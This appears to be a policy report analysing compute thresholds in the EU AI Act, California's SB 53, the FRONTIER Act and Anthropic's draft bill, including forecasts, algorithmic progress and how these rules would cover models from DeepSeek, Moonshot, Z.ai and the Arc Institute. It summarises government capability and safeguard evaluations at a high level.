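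24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) gives the draft's compute threshold as 10^25 operations, the same as the EU's and a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. The published accounts are less clear on whether the draft also has a size condition, which is the point that matters most for start-ups.

The policy paper behind the draft does include a research spending test. In that framework, published in June, Anthropic (2026) recommended covering developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research and development budget above $1 billion. The revenue test counts only income from AI, not, for example, a supermarket chain's grocery sales. A laboratory with no sales that met the compute threshold would also be covered if its research budget were large enough.

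CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters the bill represents the framework's proposals, which suggests that the size condition carried over. However, Baker Botts attributes the condition specifically to the framework when it describes the bill, and Anthropic's head of federal affairs has said that the draft doesn't include everything the company wants. Anthropic therefore appears to support a size condition, but it is unclear whether its draft contains one.

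The choice of trigger changes which firms are covered, in ways that are hard to guess from the thresholds alone. The table adds **Firm C**, an established software company that earns $600 million a year from AI, spends $300 million a year developing it, and has trained a model using 3 × 10^25 operations. The table assumes that Firm A spends its $2 billion evenly and that neither A nor C plans to spend more than $1 billion this year.

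| Rule | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Basic duties | Basic duties | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act | Large tier | Basic duties | Not covered |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Anthropic's June framework | Not covered | Covered | Covered |

Firm A has the most duties under the FRONTIER Act and none under Anthropic's framework, even though the framework has a lower compute threshold. Firm A fails the framework's size condition because its AI revenue is below $500 million and its annual spending, about $670 million, is below $1 billion. Lowering the compute threshold covers more models only from companies that already meet the size condition.

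Anthropic's proposal could matter a good deal for large developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer's framework has to cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a capable model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations falls outside it. Anthropic's threshold would cover that model. Anthropic's proposal would also require a risk report every six months on all the models a company offers to outsiders and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. That comes close to the regular company-wide reporting that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed.

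### Would it reach start-ups?

Sacks criticized the compute threshold on X on 17 October, writing that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable if it were limited to true frontier companies, but that as written it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his further argument, on 30 November, that 10^25 is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP of the leading models, and that established companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

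If the draft has no size condition, he is largely right about its reach. At the price Heim and Koessler assumed, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million. If prices keep falling at the rate they cite, it will cost less than $2 million by late 2028. Hundreds of start-ups can raise that much. Many of them build products on other companies' models and may not want to train one that large, but the bill would no longer be limited to a handful of companies.

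If the draft has the framework's size condition, the objection mostly fails. A start-up would need $500 million in yearly AI revenue, or a research budget of more than $1 billion, for the law to apply. Falling chip prices would not change those figures, and the framework adjusts the revenue threshold for inflation. More companies would pass the revenue threshold as the AI industry grew, so "eventually" might prove right for successful firms, but they would no longer be small developers.

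Sacks's comparison with the leading models also doesn't show whether a model is dangerous, which is what a regulator needs to know. A factor of 100 in compute shows only how far a model is from the most expensive ones. The FRONTIER Act's threshold is ten times below the leading models, and that alone doesn't show whether the threshold is too low. Companies that offer such models in the EU already face a presumption at 10^25 FLOP with no exemption for size, so they already bear part of the cost Sacks describes.

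Sacks would rather have no approval regime. In September, he argued that product liability should discipline AI companies (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability has the advantage of needing no trigger, since a company of any size can be sued if its product causes harm. But it applies only after the harm, and a start-up couldn't pay for a catastrophe that cost $1 billion. So liability would encourage testing most at companies with a lot to lose.

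Safety advocates, by contrast, criticised the draft as too weak. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that critics objected to letting evaluators certify themselves without a licence, because they might compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks. Poor checks would make a wide trigger less valuable. Critics also objected that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before it could block a model, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary issue an order directly.

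### Revisions and the state of the bills

Anthropic's published reply came from Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs. Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces it with hostile commentary. Cimino promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws to make it clearer that states could set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He presented the text as a starting point for discussion. Anthropic's easiest answer to Sacks is the size condition in its own framework, and the company could settle the matter by publishing a draft that includes it.

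Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes him calling the new proposals "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation". He now wants risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, as well as before release. The Greek technology outlet InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that government agencies or licensed third parties would run the mandatory tests, which would address the complaint about self-certified evaluators. Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed.

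That last change matters for smaller developers because, if states can exceed the federal minimum, California could require tests from a company like Firm A even if Congress did not. The compute threshold seems to have stayed at 10^25, since Sacks was still objecting to that figure on the day Amodei published his outline.

None of these texts was law at the start of December 2026. The FRONTIER Act was a bill in the House, and Anthropic's text was an early, private draft when Baker Botts described it on 5 November. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted their own bill on catastrophic risks from AI. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. If theirs lapses, Obernolte and Trahan would have to reintroduce it, which would give them a chance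 to drop the revenue test and let the Under Secretary lower the thresholds.

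## How well training compute predicts capability

All the laws and bills described so far use training compute as a trigger, either alone or with a financial condition. This trigger can identify the right models only if models trained with more compute are generally more capable. That is roughly true of the strongest models but much less true of the rest, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less compute.

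### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler start from scaling laws, the regular relationships researchers have measured between the compute used to train a model and its error rate. They add that training compute is known early, can be checked by outsiders, and is hard to manipulate. With a given set of methods, a company can't cut its compute without getting a weaker model.

They admit that compute predicts capability only roughly. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly, and on a few tasks larger models have done worse than smaller ones. The danger also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well institutions cope with an attack. They therefore propose using compute only as a first filter.

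Outsiders mostly can't yet check how much training compute a developer used. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that the EU, the US executive order and the UK's voluntary scheme all relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical means of verifying them. Cloud companies' billing records help, but each company sees only its own customers, and the records don't cover training that a developer does on its own chips.

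### Evidence from 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, with its training compute, developer and release period. Ten times as much training compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%.

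Across all 809 models, however, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores. It explained far more for the top models. The researchers attributed to compute 88% of the score of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best model in their last period.

That second figure probably overstates how much of the later progress came from compute, because the study starts from a model smaller than the best one available. It treats Meta's Llama 2 70B as the best model of its first period, which ran to September 2023, although OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-4 that March. In the study, the top model's compute grows nearly 5,000-fold in about two years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth for the most compute-intensive models at about fivefold a year, which would be about 25-fold in two years.

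Differences between models from the same company may matter more to a regulator. After allowing for developer and release period, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. At that ratio, a company could get the same score from a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, above both the EU and US thresholds, and one trained with 5 × 10^24, below both. Some of the spread reflects specialisation, since a model tuned for one subject may do badly on a general test.

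### What the critics got right in 2024

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) argued that small models were increasingly matching or beating large ones. One of its examples was Cohere's own Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter model that outperformed the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. Cohere builds language models, so it had a commercial interest in the answer.

Such examples compare parameters rather than compute. By the shortcut formula, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, the same as training one with 120 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens.

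Later evidence on compute supports Cohere's claim. Mertens and colleagues tracked the smallest model from a major developer that could reach a fixed MMLU-Pro score, and found that the compute it needed fell 50-fold over the period they studied. The score was only 15% after correcting for guessing, so the result shows how quickly the compute needed for older abilities falls, but it doesn't show that small models rival the best ones.

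The historical data in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* include four models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2023, and by April 2025 there were about 30. Cohere's claim that existing models were unlikely to meet the thresholds, and that the rules would therefore overlook present risks, has also held up poorly.

Cohere also objected that capability isn't the same as risk. It compared compute to electrical wattage, which is harmless in a refrigerator but dangerous in a loose live wire. This objection, like Newsom's suggestion of rules based on use, applies better to hospital software than to the catastrophic harms these laws target.

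Dean Ball, who later wrote the entity-based proposal with Ramakrishnan, made an economic argument against compute thresholds in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 post on his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. Companies already want to spend less on compute, and a threshold gives them another reason to use less. A rule based on size gives few companies a reason to shrink, because they generally want to grow. Ball concluded that if lawmakers raised the threshold as the best models grew, smaller developers would soon reach the same abilities while staying below it. If lawmakers left it alone, it would eventually cover much of the industry.

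He was right about efficiency, but the leading companies still kept making their largest training runs bigger, and the cheap models came after those. Neither Ball nor Cohere gave an example of a developer keeping a run small to escape a law.

In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, Ball also predicted that autumn that other developers would copy OpenAI's o1, a "reasoning model" that works through a problem at length before answering. They did, and Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that every model to set a new record on their capability scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

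More tentatively, Ball suggested that developers might split a training run among many data centres so that no single one revealed the run's full size. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) still treated this as a future threat. Splitting a run doesn't reduce the total compute a developer must report, but it would make a false report harder to catch.

### Better algorithms

Compute thresholds don't adjust automatically when training methods improve, because they measure how many operations a developer used, not how capable the resulting model is.

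Ho and colleagues estimated the rate by combining 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. Capability on this scale rises by roughly the same amount each time compute doubles, so they fitted a simple equation:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the training methods. The estimate of k is 0.168, the average across three families of Llama models, which were used because models within a family differ in size but share a training method. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year. This sixfold estimate is uncertain because k varied between families, and the full range runs from no reduction to a 50-fold reduction a year.

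Under the same equation, compute alone leaves much of the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 unexplained. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on the scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Reaching GPT-5's score with GPT-4's methods would take about 500 times GPT-4's compute, or roughly 10^28 operations. That is ten times the figure David Sacks gave for the leading models of late 2026, more than a year after GPT-5's release.

Other estimates vary widely. Mertens and colleagues found that methods shared across the industry made training 7.5 times more efficient between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5-fold a year. Barnett, whose paper argues that governments should keep the option of halting AI development, gives a range of threefold to 60-fold from earlier studies. The last column of the table below applies each rate to an ability that takes 10^26 operations today.

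| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Reason Foundation | 1.7-fold | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2- to 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 to 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Mertens and colleagues | About 3.5-fold | About 8 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) | 2.8 × 10^24 (range 4 × 10^22 to 10^26) |
| Barnett | 3- to 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^22 to 1.1 × 10^25 |

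A cautious middle assumption is that the compute needed to train a model with a given ability falls threefold each year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations now would then take 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two. After two years, the training run would be at about a ninth of the US threshold and barely above the EU one, and it would fall below the EU threshold little more than a month later. At Heim and Koessler's price for compute, the run would by then cost about $8 million instead of $70 million, even if chip prices didn't fall.

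Progress may not be this smooth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale) to one change, the switch from an older network design to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. It also finds that better methods help large training runs more than small ones. An earlier study estimated a 22,000-fold gain over a decade, but for tiny runs of 10^16 operations the gain may have been only 20-fold. This is somewhat reassuring about hobbyists, but less so about a company spending several million dollars, whose runs are a billion times larger than that.

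A compute threshold does not have to fall as fast as algorithms improve. Heim and Koessler treat the rate of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on that decline, because society may also get better at defending itself. If software companies fixed vulnerabilities faster, for example, a model with a given hacking ability would do less damage.

### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

The EU, California and the FRONTIER Act all count the computation used for reinforcement learning. But they give every operation the same weight, and an operation at this stage can improve capability much more than one in pre-training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training, such as reinforcement learning, can improve a model as much as a five- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and another 20% of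 that for reinforcement learning reaches a total of 9.6 × 10^25, just under the US threshold. If the reinforcement learning is equivalent to a fivefold increase in compute, the model performs like one trained with 4 × 10^26 operations and no reinforcement learning.

Heim and Koessler doubted that such methods would let a model overtake others trained with far more compute. Reasoning models have weakened that view. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from September 2024, scores 2.16 on the scale used by Ho and colleagues. GPT-4.5, a much larger model that OpenAI released five months later without reasoning training, scores 2.09.

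### Computation at the time of use

A reasoning model also does better when it uses more computation to answer a question, and that computation happens after training. At two operations per parameter for each token, the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model needs about 2 × 10^14 operations for a 1,000-token answer. If a user lets it try the problem 100 times and reason for 50,000 tokens each time, the total is 10^18 operations, or 5,000 times as many. That is still less than a ten-millionth of the 1.2 × 10^25 operations used to train it.

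The legal total does not include computation at the time of use. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU AI Act, the revoked US executive order and the UK's emerging code of practice, and found no duty tied to such computation. The definitions in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act also count only training and later modification. A pre-release trigger probably could not count computation during use, since each user decides how long to run the model after release.

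Ansari suggests that a model needing 10^26 training operations to show an ability in a single attempt might need only 10^24 if it could try repeatedly. These figures are illustrative, and the saving will differ between tasks. Repeated attempts help most when the user can tell which one worked, as with a program that either breaks into a system or doesn't. They help less with a laboratory procedure that takes weeks to try. Barnett adds that if each use of a dangerous ability required an enormous amount of computation, only people with large computing clusters could use it.

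### Distillation

According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), distillation, in which a "student" model learns from a stronger "teacher", separates a model's abilities from the original training run. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate of algorithmic progress for a similar reason, which is that the compute used in the final run may be a poor guide to where the ability came from.

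Suppose the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model is the teacher. It writes 1 trillion tokens of private training data for a student with 20 billion parameters. The operations are as follows:

- training the student: 6 × (2 × 10^10) × 10^12 = 1.2 × 10^23;
- writing the data: 2 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^23;
- training the teacher: 1.2 × 10^25.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, the student's developer counts the first two but not the third, the teacher's training. The total is 3.2 × 10^23, about a thirtieth of the threshold for systemic risk. Including the teacher's training would have put the student over that threshold. SB 53 counts the student's own training and later improvement, a total slightly more than a thousandth of the California threshold.

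Leaving the teacher model's compute out of the student's total makes sense for most students. Otherwise, a university that distilled a small translation tool from a leading model would have the same duties as the company that built the leading model. But when a student acquires a dangerous ability from its teacher, the total no longer reflects what the student can do.

### Building on an existing model

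A developer can also start from somebody else's trained model and fine-tune it, add parameters to it or combine it with others. Ball gave the example of Sakana AI, a Japanese company that used very little computation to merge open models into one that scored better than any of the originals. He cautioned that nobody knew how widely the method would work.

The EU's one-third rule and SB 53's definitions both depend on how much computation the new developer adds. This is a small problem if the original developer tested the base model and the modification adds little. It is a bigger problem if every ingredient was below the threshold, because then nobody had to test any of them.

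### How many models will pass each threshold

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (April 2025), Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will pass fixed training compute thresholds by 2028. They started with the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes using the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models at least a tenth the size of the largest used about 90% of training compute. They ran the forecast 1,000 times with varying assumptions.

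The first two rows below are running totals at the end of each year, while the last row counts only models released that year. Brackets show the range that contained 90% of the runs.

| Models | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
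| Within a factor of ten of the largest, new | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The forecast for 10^25 has held up so far. It put the total at 23 models at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI had found 24, although Kumar and Manning had set the size of that year's largest model to match Epoch's data. By mid-2025 Epoch listed 33 models, about halfway between the forecasts for the ends of 2024 and 2025. Epoch couldn't rule out another 22, so the true count may have been well above the forecast.

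There is less evidence for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The low end of the forecast for the end of 2025 was three such models, and Epoch's mid-2025 list has two, which is too few to show whether the forecast is too high.

The forecast is also only an indirect guide to a regulator's workload. It includes models that nobody offers in the EU or the US, and it leaves out modified versions. Its database covers only notable models, so it is more likely to miss models far behind the leaders.

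### A threshold that moves with the largest model

A law could set a relative threshold instead of a fixed one, covering any model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest so far. This is appealing because a regulator would have a steady workload of about 15 new models a year, as the bottom row of the table shows.

Developers need to know the threshold before they train, and a rival's secret training run could change it. Kumar and Manning describe a version in which the regulator sets the threshold from the largest existing model and applies it for the next three months. The regulator would still need reliable training compute totals from the leading companies.

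Heim and Koessler infer that the Commission should raise the 10^25 threshold as the leading models grow, because the EU's capability test is already relative. Cohere also wanted a moving threshold, but one based on capability that would cover models near the top of regularly updated benchmarks.

A relative threshold keeps the number of covered models steady by letting uncovered models become more capable. The table tracks three rules whose thresholds all start at 10^26 operations. It assumes that the largest model today was trained with 10^27 operations, and that this figure grows fivefold a year while algorithms improve threefold.

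| Rule | Threshold after two years | Compute needed today for the same ability |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | 10^26 | 9 × 10^26 |
| A tenth of the largest model | 2.5 × 10^27 | 2.25 × 10^28 |
| Lowered to track a fixed ability | 1.1 × 10^25 | 10^26 |

After two years, a model just below the relative threshold would be far more capable than any model that exists now, and its developer would have no duty to test it. A relative threshold is acceptable if the purpose is to study the newest and least understood models, but it guards poorly against a particular danger, because a model that can help make a biological weapon doesn't become safer when a rival trains a bigger one.

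The third rule deals with that danger but would cover a rapidly growing number of developers. Officials couldn't adopt it under the FRONTIER Act because they could only raise the threshold.

### Which error grows

Both errors grow if the threshold stays fixed. Kumar and Manning's median forecast has 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, but only about 15 new ones a year near the frontier. The EU presumes that models above this threshold match the most advanced ones, but by then most of them would be well behind. This error takes up developers' and regulators' time, and officials can see it because developers have to report the models.

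Models below the threshold are harder to observe, but their lag behind the leading models can be roughly estimated. If leading developers use five times as much compute each year and better algorithms make that compute three times as effective, their effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A developer using current methods and 10^25 operations, a hundredth of the leaders' compute, would then be about 20 months behind them. An unusually efficient team, or one that distilled a leading model, could be closer.

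A compute threshold still identifies the most advanced models, but developers who stay below it can match those models later. If training efficiency triples each year, a developer could match today's leading models with just under 10^26 operations by about the start of 2029. At the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimate, it could do so by the spring of 2028. If today's leading models are dangerous enough to need testing, by then the US threshold will leave equally dangerous models untested.

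## Models from smaller developers, checked against each law

Several developers have built capable models with far less compute than the US laws require for coverage. Examples include five general-purpose models from Chinese companies and Evo 2, a biology model from an American non-profit. California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would almost certainly not cover any of the six because the models used too little compute, whatever their developers' revenue or spending.

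### How much compute the models used

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model activates 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The shortcut formula gives:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The company's hardware figures support this. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which works out at about 3.4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip. That is close to the 4 × 10^14 used in the SB 1047 cost example for the similar H100.

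DeepSeek estimated that V3's full training run cost $5.576 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour and excluding earlier research and experiments. It also reported that V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading models of the time whose developers kept the parameters private. V3 used about a third of the compute that triggers the EU presumption and about a thirtieth of the US threshold.

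Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, used slightly less compute to train Kimi K2. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, which implies about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from 2026, is a borderline case in the EU. It has 49 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The formula gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% below the EU threshold. The true total is probably above the threshold, because the formula leaves out everything after pre-training. After pre-training, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to make separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them into one. The European Commission counts such computation, which would only have to equal about 3% of the pre-training total to bring the model up to the threshold.

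The number of training tokens is unknown for the other two Chinese models. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on an earlier version, gives 40 billion active parameters. If GLM-5.2 is the same size, training it on 33 trillion tokens, the number used for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, would take 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 104 billion active parameters, according to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, a copy of the developer's model card. It would pass the EU threshold at about 16 trillion tokens and reach 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP at 33 trillion. To reach the US threshold in pre-training, Kimi K3 would need about 160 trillion tokens, and a model the size of GLM-5 would need more than 400 trillion.

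Evo 2 works with DNA instead of language. The Arc Institute, a non-profit in California, developed it with Nvidia and university researchers and released it openly in February 2025. The largest version has 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. If each letter counts as a token, training took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

### What each law would cover

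The table shows how each law and bill would apply if it had been in force when the developer released the model, and if the developer had offered the model in the EU and the US. "Not presumed" means the model is below the EU's compute threshold, though the EU's testing duties could still apply to it through the capability test or a designation.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Developer's money | EU AI Act | SB 1047 | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | AEGIS draft |
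|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Revenue unknown; $5.6 million for the final run | Not presumed | No | No | No | No |
| Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | Unknown | Not presumed | No | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 before later training | Unknown | Probably | No | No | No | Unclear |
| GLM-5.2 | Unknown; perhaps 8 × 10^24 | $105 million revenue in 2025 | Unclear | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not | Unclear |
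| Kimi K3 | Unknown; perhaps 2 × 10^25 | Unknown | Probably | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not | Unclear |
| Evo 2 | 2.2 × 10^24 | Non-profit; revenue unknown | No | No | No | No | No |

These models don't reach even the basic tier of SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act, so removing every revenue and spending test from both laws would not change the table. Representative Scott Franklin, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, says in a statement from Jay Obernolte's office that tying coverage to research investment spares smaller innovators. The compute threshold already spares the developers of these models, regardless of their budgets.

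SB 1047 would have excluded DeepSeek-V3 on cost as well, because training the model cost about one-eighteenth of the bill's $100 million threshold. Newsom's complaint about smaller models therefore applies well to V3, but the law he signed a year later does not cover the model either.

Company size would start to matter if lawmakers lowered the compute threshold to 10^25, as Anthropic proposes. Kimi K3 would probably pass that threshold and DeepSeek-V4-Pro might. Whether their developers had to test them would then depend on a size condition that may or may not be in the AEGIS draft, and on company accounts that outsiders mostly can't see. The cost of a final training run doesn't establish a developer's size, because it excludes most of what a company spends on research. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer. SB 53 counts the revenue of companies under common control, so DeepSeek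 could have a large developer's revenue even if it sold little AI.

Z.ai has published more about its finances, having listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government unit that tests advanced models, reports in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025 and had doubled every year since 2022. Its stock market value had reached $65 billion by July 2026. On the estimates of $70 million to $139 million, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost at most about 0.2% of that value.

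If Z.ai trained such a model next year, SB 53 would put the company in the lower tier. If its revenue kept doubling, it would pass $500 million in 2028. Because the law uses the previous year's revenue, Z.ai would not become a large frontier developer until January 2029. Z.ai already passes the FRONTIER Act's $50 million revenue test, and that bill would give it the heavier duties as soon as its AI spending over three years reached $1 billion.

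Moonshot may reach the US compute threshold sooner. If Kimi K3 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, Moonshot's largest run would have grown sevenfold in a year. Another year at that rate would bring it to about 1.5 × 10^26. This forecast is weak evidence about the date because it rests on one known figure and one guess, but it suggests that the revenue tests could soon matter for companies the compute threshold now excludes.

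The EU's coverage of DeepSeek could be brief, because better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. In September 2026, the company reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that a new base model performed on a par with V4-Pro's while activating far fewer parameters (listed as 8 or 16 billion). If DeepSeek trained the new model on the same 33 trillion tokens, training took between 1.6 and 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU threshold. DeepSeek ran the comparison itself, on models that had not yet gone through later training, and it credits better training data for part of the gain.

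The EU Act, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would exempt Evo 2 even if it had been trained with 100 times the compute, because it isn't a general-purpose model. Its training compute was about 22 times the biological threshold in President Biden's executive order, but the order was revoked a month before the Arc Institute released the model.

### What testing happened anyway

These models may have been tested even without a legal duty, but what their developers published varies a great deal. The contents list of *DeepSeek-V4* includes evaluations of Chinese writing, search, office tasks and coding, but has no section on weapons, hacking or loss of control. The V3 report has no such section either. DeepSeek had no duty to disclose tests, so it may have run some on these risks without publishing them.

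According to CAISI, Z.ai published no benchmark results for GLM-5.2's hacking ability, resistance to hijacking by attackers, or safeguards. Moonshot did more with Kimi K3, running its own hacking tests, which the newsletter arxiviq summarises in *Kimi K3*. K3 found 16 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software. But when tested on turning limited access to a computer into full control, it failed to produce a working attack in 75% of cases.

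As a precaution, Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data, then checked that the model did poorly on such viruses. That check was a relevant safety test for a specialised model, and no law required it. Because the model's parameters are public, someone could still train it further on viral genomes.

CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) have run their own tests on several of the Chinese models. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of K2, on 6 November 2025. CAISI evaluated it that month and found it the most capable Chinese model up to then. CAISI also evaluated DeepSeek-V4-Pro in April 2026 (CAISI, 2026). To test DeepSeek and Z.ai models, CAISI downloads the public parameters and runs them on its own servers, so those tests come after release.

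CAISI published its report on GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after Z.ai released the model for anyone to download. CAISI used nine benchmarks covering hacking, software, science and mathematics. For the capability tests, it switched off the outer safeguards on the US models so that refusals would not lower their scores. It tested safeguards separately, with the US models set up as the public gets them.

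GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests. When CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved writing working attacks on software but stated no malicious purpose, it never refused. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the US models did. The biology benchmark scored only willingness to answer and level of detail, and CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. The results therefore can't show whether GLM-5.2 would help somebody make a biological weapon, one of the main dangers these laws address.

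The test of Kimi K3 came earlier in the release process. Moonshot put the model online as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. In between, on 23 July, the two agencies published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It had two parts:

- ExploitBench gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and scores how far it gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so on 20 of the 41 on average.
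- "The Last Ones" is a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best US models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, against six and seven for the two strongest models.

The agencies concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if somebody directed it to and gave it a way in. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulation had no active defenders and did not penalise actions that would set off an alarm, so a real network would usually be harder to attack. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The average step reached gives only a loose idea of progress because the later steps require more work and more specialist knowledge, according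 to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

The agencies tested K3 before its open release, but the testing was narrow. K3's hosting arrangements limited them to a small set of hacking evaluations, and they published nothing on biology. They published their results four days before Moonshot's deadline. If they had found something alarming, none of the laws in the table would clearly have let them delay the release.

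### How far behind the leaders these models are

The 2026 estimates put open-weight models roughly four to eight months behind the best closed ones. The gap depends on the model, the ability tested and who measured it.

| Model | Estimate from | Lag | Measured on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | *DeepSeek-V4* | 3 to 6 months | Reasoning benchmarks |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | CAISI | About 8 months | Combined capability score |
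| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | About 6 months | Combined capability score |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | About 4 months | Hacking |

The eight-month figure comes from Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026). CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with specific models instead, and found it about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The GLM-5.2 lags in the table are the times between those models' releases and its own.

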